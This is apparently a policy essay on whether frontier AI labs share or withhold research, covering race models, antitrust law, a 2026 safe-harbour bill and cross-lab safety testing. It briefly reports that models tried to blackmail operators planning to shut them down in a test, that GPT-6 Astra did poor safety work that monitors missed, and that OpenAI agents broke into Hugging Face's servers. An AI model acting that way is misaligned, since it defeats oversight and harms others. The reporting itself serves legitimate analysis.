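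Anthropic had been much more open in July. It published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so an attacker could do little with the details. The December findings involved cryptography that people still use, which is a good reason to withhold the methods even from a company that is not a competitor.

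A competitor could also use the missing dates to see which lab had made such discoveries first and how quickly its models were improving. But the dates might also help a hostile government judge how hard the weaknesses are to find, so their absence does not show that the labs were protecting a commercial lead. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had little lead over each other to protect, since both had made discoveries of this kind.

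Other developers still learned that unreleased American models could find weaknesses in older encryption standards, which may encourage them to look for such weaknesses too. The labs argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They urged a faster move to newer standards without these flaws, and brought their own deadline for switching forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

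That remedy limited how long the discoveries could stay secret. A software company can fix a flaw in its own program before announcing it, but here banks, hospitals and government offices all have to replace their encryption, and someone has to tell them why it is urgent.

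## What does withholding do to the progress of safety and capabilities research?

When labs withhold what they learn, they repeat one another's work and have fewer results to build on. Followers take longer to catch up, and outsiders check less of what the labs find. These effects tend to slow research. The delay is a loss for safety research, but people who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome it in capabilities research.

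### Repeated work

Nobody outside the labs can measure how much work they repeat, but a change in American patent law shows what happens when inventors learn of each other's work sooner. Until late 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. It now publishes most applications 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) reports that the change brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

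Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners rejected a later application because an earlier patent had already covered the idea or made it obvious. They compared patents filed just before the law took effect with patents filed just after, and checked the result with two other methods. Earlier publication reduced duplicated claims by 2.9 to 14.3 percent.

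The law did not affect European patents, so Hegde and colleagues compared them with American patents on the same inventions. After the law took effect, inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. Very similar patents overlapped less and distantly related ones overlapped more, as one would expect if inventors were avoiding what others had already claimed and borrowing ideas from less similar work.

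AI labs may repeat more of one another's work than these inventors did, because patents describe inventions that worked, whereas much of what labs repeat is probably failed experiments. But a lab that publishes a training method might spend less on finding the next one, because it has much less protection than a patent gives. In the working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues report that firms exposed to patent waits one standard deviation longer raised research spending by 4 percent after the change. Those firms could read their rivals' applications while patents protected their own inventions.

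### Fewer results to build on

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 19 programming contests on hard optimisation problems. In the early contests, everyone could see the best entries and copy from them at any time. In later contests, entries stayed hidden for the first two days. Over the same length of time, contestants submitted about 2.3 times as many record-breaking entries when they could see each other's work as when they couldn't.

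Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many components. A contestant can start afresh or improve one component of the best solution so far. Only people who can see the best solution can improve it, so the others have to improve a worse one or start afresh and hope to beat the best.

The model also explains why followers struggle to catch up when solutions are hidden. After *n* attempts, the record holder's chance of setting another record with the next attempt is proportional to 1/ln *n*, while everyone else's is proportional to 1/*n*. Between the 100th attempt and the 1,000th, the holder's chance drops by a third and everyone else's by nine tenths. Data-science contests with hidden solutions showed roughly this pattern.

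The figure of 2.3 probably overstates what openness would do for frontier AI. It counts every record, however small the improvement, and contestants kept entering even though others could copy their work. Labs also learn much about each other through hiring and finished products, so followers stay within months of the leader. Yin and Wang predict from the model that open AI development will advance faster than closed development, but they have not tested this on frontier labs.

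### Fewer outside checks

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists outside evaluation among the benefits of making parts of a model public. Safety research might need this evaluation more than capabilities research does. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about what it can do. If a training method doesn't work, the lab soon notices that the model is weak, but a safeguard that doesn't work may look fine until it is needed.

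OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, which partly supports him, although the company's own staff eventually noticed it.

Bostrom also thought that outsiders would put more of their effort into safety, because everyone benefits from safety and outsiders have less to gain from a stronger product. He accepted that the argument reverses for an unusually altruistic developer, since outsiders might dilute its concern for safety.

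### The same secret in two kinds of research

Suppose three labs each look for a safeguard that all of them need, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of finding it. If they keep their results to themselves, the chance that all three end up with the safeguard is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If they share, only one lab has to find it, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent.

| Labs that end up with the discovery | Without sharing | With sharing |
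|---|---|---|
| All three | 34% | 97% |
| One or two | 63% | 0% |
| None | 3% | 3% |

If one unprotected lab can cause a disaster that harms everyone, the middle row describes a danger that sharing removes. Now suppose the discovery is a cheaper way to train stronger models. The probabilities are the same, but sharing lets the followers catch up with the leader, which loses the advantage it might have used to slow down and test its model.

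The gain from sharing a safeguard depends on several assumptions:

- Labs adopt what they receive. If a lab always uses its own discovery but uses someone else's only half the time, the 97 percent falls to 61. A safeguard that slows a model down or annoys customers might do worse still.
- The labs' chances are independent. If they all try the same ideas, they may all succeed or fail together. In the extreme case all three have the safeguard 70 percent of the time, whether they share or not.
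- The safeguard works on other labs' models. Bostrom thought that part of the solution might depend on the details of a particular system. He also warned that developers who use the same designs may share the same hidden flaw.
- Labs keep looking. A lab that can count on receiving a rival's safeguard may spend less on finding its own. In this example there is a lot of room for that, because each lab's chance would have to fall from 70 percent to about 13 before sharing did no better than secrecy.

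Many real safeguards also improve the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Sharing such a safeguard protects more labs but also narrows the gap between competitors.

### What Bostrom expected from openness

In 2017 the leading companies still presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its public image. Bostrom asked whether the world should want this openness to continue, and concluded that it depended on what developers were open about.

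| Openness about | Bostrom's judgement | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Good in the near term, but dangerous close to very advanced AI | The leading labs have closed, but are still close together |
| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Labs share many of them, though some also made models more capable |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify a race | Warnings have reached defenders and competitors alike |
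| Goals and governance | Good, because they build trust | OpenAI's published promise to help a rival near the goal did not prevent a race |

His main worry about sharing science and code was that it would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. If a finished system then needs six more months of work to make it controllable, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A team may also lose the lead if its safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

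Bostrom thought that openness would probably also speed up AI development, but he gave this less weight because he expected the effect to be modest. He thought a single developer's decision to publish would probably speed research up. In his view, a law or social norm that made everyone publish could either speed it up or slow it down, because it would reduce duplicated work but also the profits that pay for research.

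He also saw benefits in a close race, since it would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. But he thought it would be harder to agree on limits in a world with many competing developers.

Bostrom's warning that a project could publish while advanced AI was far off, then close when secrecy mattered more, has proved particularly accurate. OpenAI did roughly this. If a project can close whenever it likes, its early openness is not a believable promise to share the final benefits. Bostrom also considered that early openness might become a norm that companies found difficult to abandon, but this did not happen at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

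His expectation that safety work would stay relatively open has also held up fairly well. His argument that openness makes the race closer looks weaker. Open publication has helped followers, as when DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen. But the closest competition at the frontier is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all keep their best methods secret. Similar budgets and a shared pool of staff seem to be enough to keep the three close.

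### How rivalry affects speed

Two recent models examine why a close race might be dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of getting there first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe.

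When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

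These results give the direction of each effect but not its size. The model bears on secrecy only indirectly, because its firms choose how to divide their resources, not whether to share what they know. If a published method allowed more firms to compete, the race would become riskier. But if the method only saved money for the firms already racing, it would be like an increase in each firm's resources. In the model, such an increase always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of it on safety.

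Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a similar race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses what share to allocate to capabilities research. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

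A lab compares the benefit of one more month's delay with the cost. It slows down only until a further month would reduce the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is how much they discount payoffs each month, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* is how strongly a head start affects who wins. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, *π* at 0.5 and *κ* at 0.075, the threshold is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept another month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because together they would count the whole hazard instead of a third of it each, and nobody would gain a head start.

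| Situation | Computing power for capabilities research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
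| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, and what would follow from a contest that strong.

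The results are sensitive to the assumed risk of full-speed development. If that risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the gap is 21 points instead of 69. If it is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

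### If every lab published at once

In Gan's main model, labs keep their findings private. He then supposes that every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all work from one shared frontier. In this case, the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule, which is the opposite of what Bostrom feared.

When the three labs share their research, each lab's work brings every lab's arrival forward equally, so it can't improve its own odds of winning, which stay at one in three. If a lab's contribution moves the shared frontier by a third as much as a joint effort would, the lab gets a third of the time saved and bears a third of the added hazard. It therefore balances time against danger exactly as the three labs would if they decided together. The race is safer because labs lose private reward for their research, the same loss that Arrow worried would lead inventors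 to do too little of it.

Bostrom and Gan reach different conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of openness. Bostrom's developers share their algorithms but can still pull ahead with more computing power or a final step they keep private, while Gan's labs have no way to pull ahead. A real industry would be closer to Bostrom's case, and Gan gives three reasons: labs publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

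Even a modest delay in publishing restores some of the competition. Google DeepMind's embargo lasts six months. With Gan's value of *κ*, a lead of that length over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent. Gan's result also would not hold if only one lab published everything, since its rivals could use its findings and withhold their own.

Gan varies how much safety research teaches each lab, though the model does not include labs sharing safety findings. When safety research teaches them a quarter more, labs put more computing power into capabilities, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if they raced no faster. This suggests that sharing safety research would still be worthwhile, but that labs would lose about a quarter of the benefit by going faster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model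 of two firms, there is still an equilibrium in which both race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

### Secrecy as a safety measure

People who defend secrecy on safety grounds usually have capabilities research in mind. A lab that keeps a powerful training method to itself delays its spread to developers who would use it carelessly or to cause harm. The delay gives governments and safety researchers time to prepare, and may give a careful leading lab room to test its models properly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is at its highest, sharing a method that cut the leading lab's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster that lab accepts from 70 percent to 90 percent.

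The best reply is that secrecy protects whichever lab is ahead, whether or not it is careful. In the example of three labs, suppose the discovery is a training method and one lab is more careful than the others. Without sharing, the chance that the careful lab finds the method and both others miss it is 6 percent (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3). The careful lab must also be willing to use its lead for safety, and outsiders have little way to check whether it does. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 percent to 35. The risk falls from 75 percent to 57, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

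A lead must also be long enough to be useful. By most estimates, the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example would use up the closed labs' lead over open models. No leading lab is that far ahead of the others. Keeping followers behind may even make them less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded from their experiment that players who lagged were more likely to choose Unsafe development, though no other researchers have yet tested this with new participants.

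The case against secrecy is strongest for safeguards, because a lab that lacks one can cause an accident that hurts everybody. When a lab only summarises an experiment, outsiders cannot repeat it, so they may trust a safeguard that fails or waste months on an approach the lab has already ruled out.

A defender of secrecy can answer that labs can have their safeguards checked and share them without full publication. An evaluator can check a safeguard under a confidentiality agreement, and labs can share protective methods without explaining how they train their models. Publishing the details of a filter may also help people get around it, and a careless developer may ignore the safeguard but adopt any capability improvement that comes with it.

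This reply works well for a finished safeguard that a few evaluators can test, but less well for early research, when nobody knows which outsider will notice the mistake. It also assumes that labs will choose evaluators who are free to report bad news. The profit that secrecy allows doesn't seem a good way to fund research on catastrophic risks, either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that competition will encourage considerable safety spending for many kinds of accident, but cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that firms neglect catastrophic risks.

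These arguments support withholding a method that mainly makes AI systems stronger, especially if it would also help an attacker. They give little reason to withhold a safeguard that improves the product only slightly. For dual-use research, whether to withhold depends on how much sharing would reduce accidents compared with how much it would speed up the race, and none of the models measures both.

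### Has secrecy slowed capabilities research?

No direct evidence shows that capabilities research slowed as the labs published less. Progress has stayed rapid, as the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed, but nobody knows how fast the labs would have advanced if they had kept publishing as much as before.

Growth in computing power could easily hide a slowdown caused by secrecy. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. On those assumptions, if secrecy made research a fifth less productive, less than four months' growth in computing power would make up for the loss. An outsider looking at test scores would see models improving throughout.

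Counting discoveries does not show how withholding affects progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computing power researchers needed to develop new methods, but it leaves out methods that closed labs never published. It also relies on experiments that researchers chose to report, so it misses many failures that another lab might have repeated.

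Many open Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American labs despite having far less computing power. Building on each other's published work has probably helped them, but so have distillation and their own discoveries. They can also copy methods that the leading labs had to invent. Their progress therefore fits Yin and Wang's prediction but isn't much of a test of it.

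## Does antitrust law stop labs from sharing safety knowledge?

American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, probably allows rival labs to exchange most safety research and test one another's models. It may forbid them to agree to delay a model's release. Labs also avoid some conversations that the law probably allows, because their lawyers cannot be sure a court would agree.

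### What competitors may not agree to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", whatever the motive. The main ones are fixing prices, dividing up a market and restricting output (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Two labs therefore could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they meant to spend the money on safety research. They also could not agree that one would sell only to businesses and leave consumers to the other.

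Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The benefits usually have to be ones that competition itself would bring, such as better or cheaper products. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of antitrust experts, argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

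Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab does not violate it by deciding on its own to pause a model. The table applies Felstead's analysis to the main forms of cooperation.

| What the labs do | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange safety methods or reports of accidents | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Can improve products and save repeated work |
| Test one another's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Can reveal flaws that a lab's own staff miss |
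| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, even without a formal agreement | Makes it easier to compete less |
| Sign a contract to pause if a model fails a danger test | Considerable risk of per se illegality | Restricts output |
| Each promise a shared auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Unsettled | Restricts output, but an independent auditor applies fixed tests |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful | The labs are obeying the government |

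Testing a competitor's model carries more antitrust risk when the model is unreleased, because the tester may learn what the competitor is about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic did not face this problem when they tested each other's models in 2025, because those models were already public.

Sports leagues are a weak precedent for labs that want to defend an agreement to follow a shared auditor. Courts have applied the rule of reason to some limits that competitors set together, on the grounds that the product, such as league sport, could not exist without them. But labs already sell models without a shared auditor.

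OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI might also have conflicted with antitrust law. OpenAI could lawfully have stopped competing on its own. But it planned to work out the details in agreements with the other project, and Felstead thinks these might count as illegal restrictions on output.

European Union law similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A separate exemption covers joint research. Felstead quotes the exemption's reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent,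 which the leading labs might well exceed. If they did, they would have to assess their own agreement under the general rule.

### Why lawyers say no to lawful cooperation

State attorneys general, businesses and individuals can sue a lab under antitrust law even if it has satisfied the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases, and those who win can collect three times their actual loss.

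Suppose an exchange of test results would save a lab $5 million. Its lawyers estimate that there is a 2 percent chance a court will find the exchange illegal, and that customers' losses would be $100 million. The court would triple those losses to set damages of $300 million, so the expected cost is $6 million. That is more than the exchange would save, so the lab declines, even though the exchange is 98 percent likely to be lawful. If the court could award only the actual loss, the expected cost would be $2 million and the lab would go ahead.

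The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 limits antitrust damages to actual rather than triple damages for joint research projects that notify the two federal antitrust agencies, and guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason. It covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so labs could probably use it to design safety tests together. But it protects only work done under a contract, and it does not cover agreements that restrict how the partners distribute their products. According to Just Security, the Act is of little use for AI because researchers often need to cooperate faster than lawyers can draw up a contract. That is a good objection when an engineer finds a flaw that rivals' models may share and wants to call those rivals the same day, but it is much weaker for a year-long research project.

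Companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024 without replacing them. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume cooperation lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered research that at least three independent groups could match. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped frontier labs, which have large market shares and few equals. The labs mainly lost the general explanation of how the agencies would judge a joint project.

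A company can still ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs can still sue. These reviews and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months. Closed models are only months ahead of open ones in cybersecurity, so an answer about how to protect a new model could arrive after others have caught up with it.

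The President could offer firmer protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that he has approved for national defence. President Trump seems unlikely to use it for a slowdown, since he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" in September 2026.

Lawyers at the labs have been cautious given this uncertainty. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say, off the record, that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason the labs don't cooperate more. Small companies may find cooperation even harder because they have fewer lawyers to advise them.

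### Is the law or the rivalry in the way?

The most specific evidence that antitrust law has stopped a useful conversation comes from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum. He testified in 2026 that the law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it," he said.

Each lab can see only the accounts on its own service. If one developer spreads its questions across three labs, each sees a third of the pattern, so the labs could find the pattern more easily by comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses. To stop the developer, Just Security suggests, labs may also need to offer comparable new models only to trusted customers at first, because a Chinese developer needs access to just one of those models. The fear of antitrust law seems reasonable for such an agreement,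 which would resemble a restriction on output, but less so for sharing a list of suspicious accounts.

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Amodei had called for an exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slowdown. The lawyer Evan Miller is closer to Lehane's view. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

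These positions conflict less than they seem. Amodei wanted to coordinate a slowdown, which is the legally riskiest kind of agreement, whereas Lehane spoke broadly about safety and did not describe what the three companies had shared. Lehane and Meserole also had reasons to describe the issue as they did. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Lehane was in Washington to meet lawmakers who were worried about AI.

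Rivalry explains most of the research knowledge labs withhold better than antitrust law does. A lab can publish a training method without making an agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law gives it no reason to keep the method secret. Antitrust law also cannot explain DeepMind's embargo or OpenAI's silence about the size of its models. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, it cited its policies on sensitive information, not antitrust law.

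Antitrust law is a more plausible obstacle when labs need to talk privately and sharing would benefit all of them. Publishing the signs of a distillation campaign, for example, would show the people behind it what to change, and Anthropic loses little if its warning helps Google block the same fake accounts.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two causes:

- What labs share under existing protection. A 2015 law already protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. If labs exchange that readily but say nothing about similar risks from AI models, the law is probably the obstacle. If they share little of either, rivalry probably is.
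- Whether labs use the procedures they have. Felstead wrote in November 2025 that no lab had yet asked for a Justice Department review. This could mean that they feared the answer or that they had no project they wanted reviewed.
- Why managers turn down requests. A lab's records might show how often researchers asked to contact a competitor and who refused. What employees say off the record is a poor substitute, because blaming the lawyers is easier than admitting that the company does not want to help a rival.
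- What happens after a change in the law. If an exemption covered only some risks, and labs then shared more about those but not about others, that would be good evidence that the law had held them back.

Just Security considers antitrust fears central but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports an antitrust exemption, said that with one, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

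### What the 2026 bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that protects specified cooperation between competitors from liability. It covers six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company under their control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
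2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
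6. Weak security lets someone gain unauthorised access to AI, creating a substantial risk of any of these harms or benefiting one of the four countries.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about these risks, including software, data and staff. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce the risks. Before starting such a delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the extent of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.

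The government's voluntary review of new frontier models takes 30 days. Suppose three labs would each accept 90 days, but none wants to wait alone and lose two months of sales to the others. Today, an agreement to wait together might count as an illegal restriction on output. Under the bill, the labs could notify the department and go ahead with the agreement.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. No substantial part of what they did could serve any other purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Even if the companies met these conditions, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation if it could show that the cooperation was likely to increase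 the covered risks overall.

These limits suit a warning about stolen weights better than research that has both safety and commercial uses. For example, one lab might show another how to train a model that cannot easily hide what it is doing, using a method that also makes the model better at office work. The recipient could lose its protection if it used the method to win customers, and the two labs might struggle to prove that the exchange had only one purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been a hard case because it made models both safer and easier to sell.

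The bill also leaves out general research exchange. The fourth risk is broad enough to include much research on deception and monitoring, but none of the six risks would normally cover a way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, a cheaper training method, or a list of failed experiments. Labs that wanted to exchange those would still depend on the rule of reason and the 1993 research law.

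### The precedent from cybersecurity

The bill is modeled on an antitrust exemption that Congress created for cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that the law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing, but their statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information or defensive measures, or help each other respond to attacks.

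According to Just Security, the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain about it. Just Security gives no figures on whether they then shared more. Even if sharing rose, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the law, because a company facing more attacks has more to report and more reason to ask for help.

The precedent also supports only half of the AI bill, because the 2015 exemption covers information and assistance, not agreements to delay products. A company can tell its competitors about a computer virus and still compete with them for every customer, but labs that agree to hold back their next models stop competing for a while on what customers care about most.

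### The fear of collusion

An agreement to delay new models could benefit the labs even if it did nothing for safety. Each could keep selling its current model without spending billions to replace it or worrying that a competitor was about to release a better one. In Arrow's account, a monopolist has less reason to invent because it already profits from the old method, and an agreement to wait would put several competitors in the same position.

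Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time wanted protection from new competitors, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has described it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

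Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's poll also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law.

The sponsors reply that their exemption is narrow and leaves in place the bans on price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), lists Google and several think tanks as supporters. One supporter, Gale Slater of American Compass, accepts that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thinks the bill keeps this danger small.

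The reply is more convincing for information than for delays. The bill's list of forbidden conduct applies expressly only to exchanges of information and assistance. For a coordinated delay, the main protections are the notice, the burden of proof and the Justice Department's power to go to court. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers and smaller competitors might not know that the labs had agreed to wait, which would make it hard for them to sue. Congress could reduce the danger by protecting exchanges of information and leaving delays to the government, since labs that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

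The exemption's future is uncertain. In September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and a Senate committee had passed different versions of the bill by mid-October. Congress had not settled the final text by then.

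The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance without a vote in Congress. They have asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines they withdrew, and RAND and several other research groups urged them to cover AI. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security by August, and experts in the Chamber's poll were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

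## Which arrangements have got rival labs to share?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn one another about dangers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models. No frontier lab is known to have promised to share its training methods with a competitor. Even where the law allows sharing, a lab needs to expect something in return and to be able to tell when others are withholding knowledge.

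### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a form of words that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards.
- Threats, such as a criminal group's attempt to break into a lab's systems.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a finding that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

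The Forum's six members do not include SpaceX or any Chinese developer, so a warning may never reach a company whose model has the same flaw.

The Forum has not published the agreement's terms. Felstead describes the exchange as voluntary and notes that very few details of how it works are public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everyone else's warnings. They also know little about the exchange's results. The Forum's director testified in 2026 that members had not discussed how to counter distillation, although they may share more about ordinary security threats.

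Forum members have more reason to report attacks on their safeguards than dangerous capabilities. A lab that describes a new attack reveals little about how it trains models, and a competitor may warn it about the next one. A report of a dangerous capability also reveals how advanced the lab's models are. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel made advanced labs more willing to report because their rival did not hear the warning, but reports in the Forum go to the lab's rivals.

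### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Each gave the other API access and switched off some of the outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Neither handed over weights, training methods or unreleased models. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as developing a biological weapon. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its operator in an artificial scenario where the operator planned to shut it down.

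OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

Some of these results favored the competitor, which makes them more believable. But the scores are a poor way to rank the companies, because each lab had probably used similar tests to find and fix faults in its own models.

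The exchange avoided the main problem in the repeated two-lab game, which is that a lab may not notice for months that its rival has stopped sharing. Each company could tell immediately whether it had access to the other's models and, if it didn't, could withdraw the access it had given. The companies also gave up little by sharing, since anyone could already buy access to these models, and OpenAI had launched a newer flagship, GPT-5, before the results came out.

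The companies kept this cooperation separate from their commercial dispute. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it.

### Amodei's essay and the planned Standards Authority

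Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
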